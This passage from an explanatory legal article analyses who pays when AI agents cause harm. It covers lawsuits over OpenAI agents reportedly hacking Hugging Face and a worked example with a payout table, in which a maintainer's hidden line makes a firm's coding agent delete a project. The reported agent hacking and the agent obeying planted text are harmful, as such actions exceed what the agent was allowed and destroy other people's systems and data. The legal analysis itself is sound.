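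But the case will not determine who pays the firm. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so the court will not need to divide responsibility between a developer and a customer. No outsider tricked the agents into attacking Hugging Face. The state is also seeking penalties and changes in OpenAI's conduct, not compensation for a particular victim.

The other lawsuit comes from a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group sued in September and cites California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI. It seeks no damages either, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

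### The $40,000 under two sets of facts

The outcome depends heavily on what the maintainer wanted. Suppose in both versions below that the firm let its agent delete files without asking and had no recent backup.

In the deliberate version, the maintainer wanted agents to wipe their users' projects, and the developer had taken reasonable precautions. In the careless version, the maintainer only wanted agents to stop working, but he worded the hidden line so badly that the firm's agent wiped the project. The developer had also known for months that a flaw made its agent obey such text, but had not fixed it. A jury assigns 20% of the blame to the maintainer, 40% to the developer and 40% to the firm. The table assumes California law, treats the files as property and ignores any limits in the contracts.

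| Who bears the loss | Deliberate version | Careless version |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Developer | $0 | $16,000 |
| Firm | $0 | $16,000 |

The firm's carelessness costs it $16,000 if the maintainer was careless and nothing if he acted deliberately, although the firm behaved the same way in both cases. But suppose the maintainer has only $5,000. If he acted deliberately, the firm collects $5,000 and absorbs the other $35,000. If he was careless, the firm can collect the full $24,000 from the developer, because California makes each careless party liable for all of the victim's financial loss except the victim's own share. The developer can then try to recover $8,000 from the maintainer. The firm may therefore end up with more money if the maintainer was careless than if he acted deliberately.

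This gives the firm a strong reason to sue the developer even over a deliberate trap. Someone who had a duty to guard against a particular kind of deliberate harm and carelessly failed to do so may have to pay the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. If the developer had not fixed the same flaw in the deliberate version, the firm might recover most of its loss.

No court seems to have decided several points on which these figures depend:

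- **The agent's decision.** If a court held that it broke the chain of causation, the maintainer would owe nothing in either version. In the deliberate version, the firm would then bear the whole $40,000.
- **Data as property.** Courts have considered this in other disputes, but apparently not for files that an agent deleted on a stranger's instructions. If the files do not count, the firm could recover nothing for negligence and would bear the whole loss in the careless version.
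- **The developer's duty.** If developers need not protect users from planted text, the $16,000 share in the careless version would fall on the maintainer and the firm.
- **Ordinary care by users.** Many people let coding agents work without approving each step. If a jury considered that reasonable, the firm's share in the careless version could fall to nothing, and the maintainer and the developer would have to pay the full $40,000 between them.
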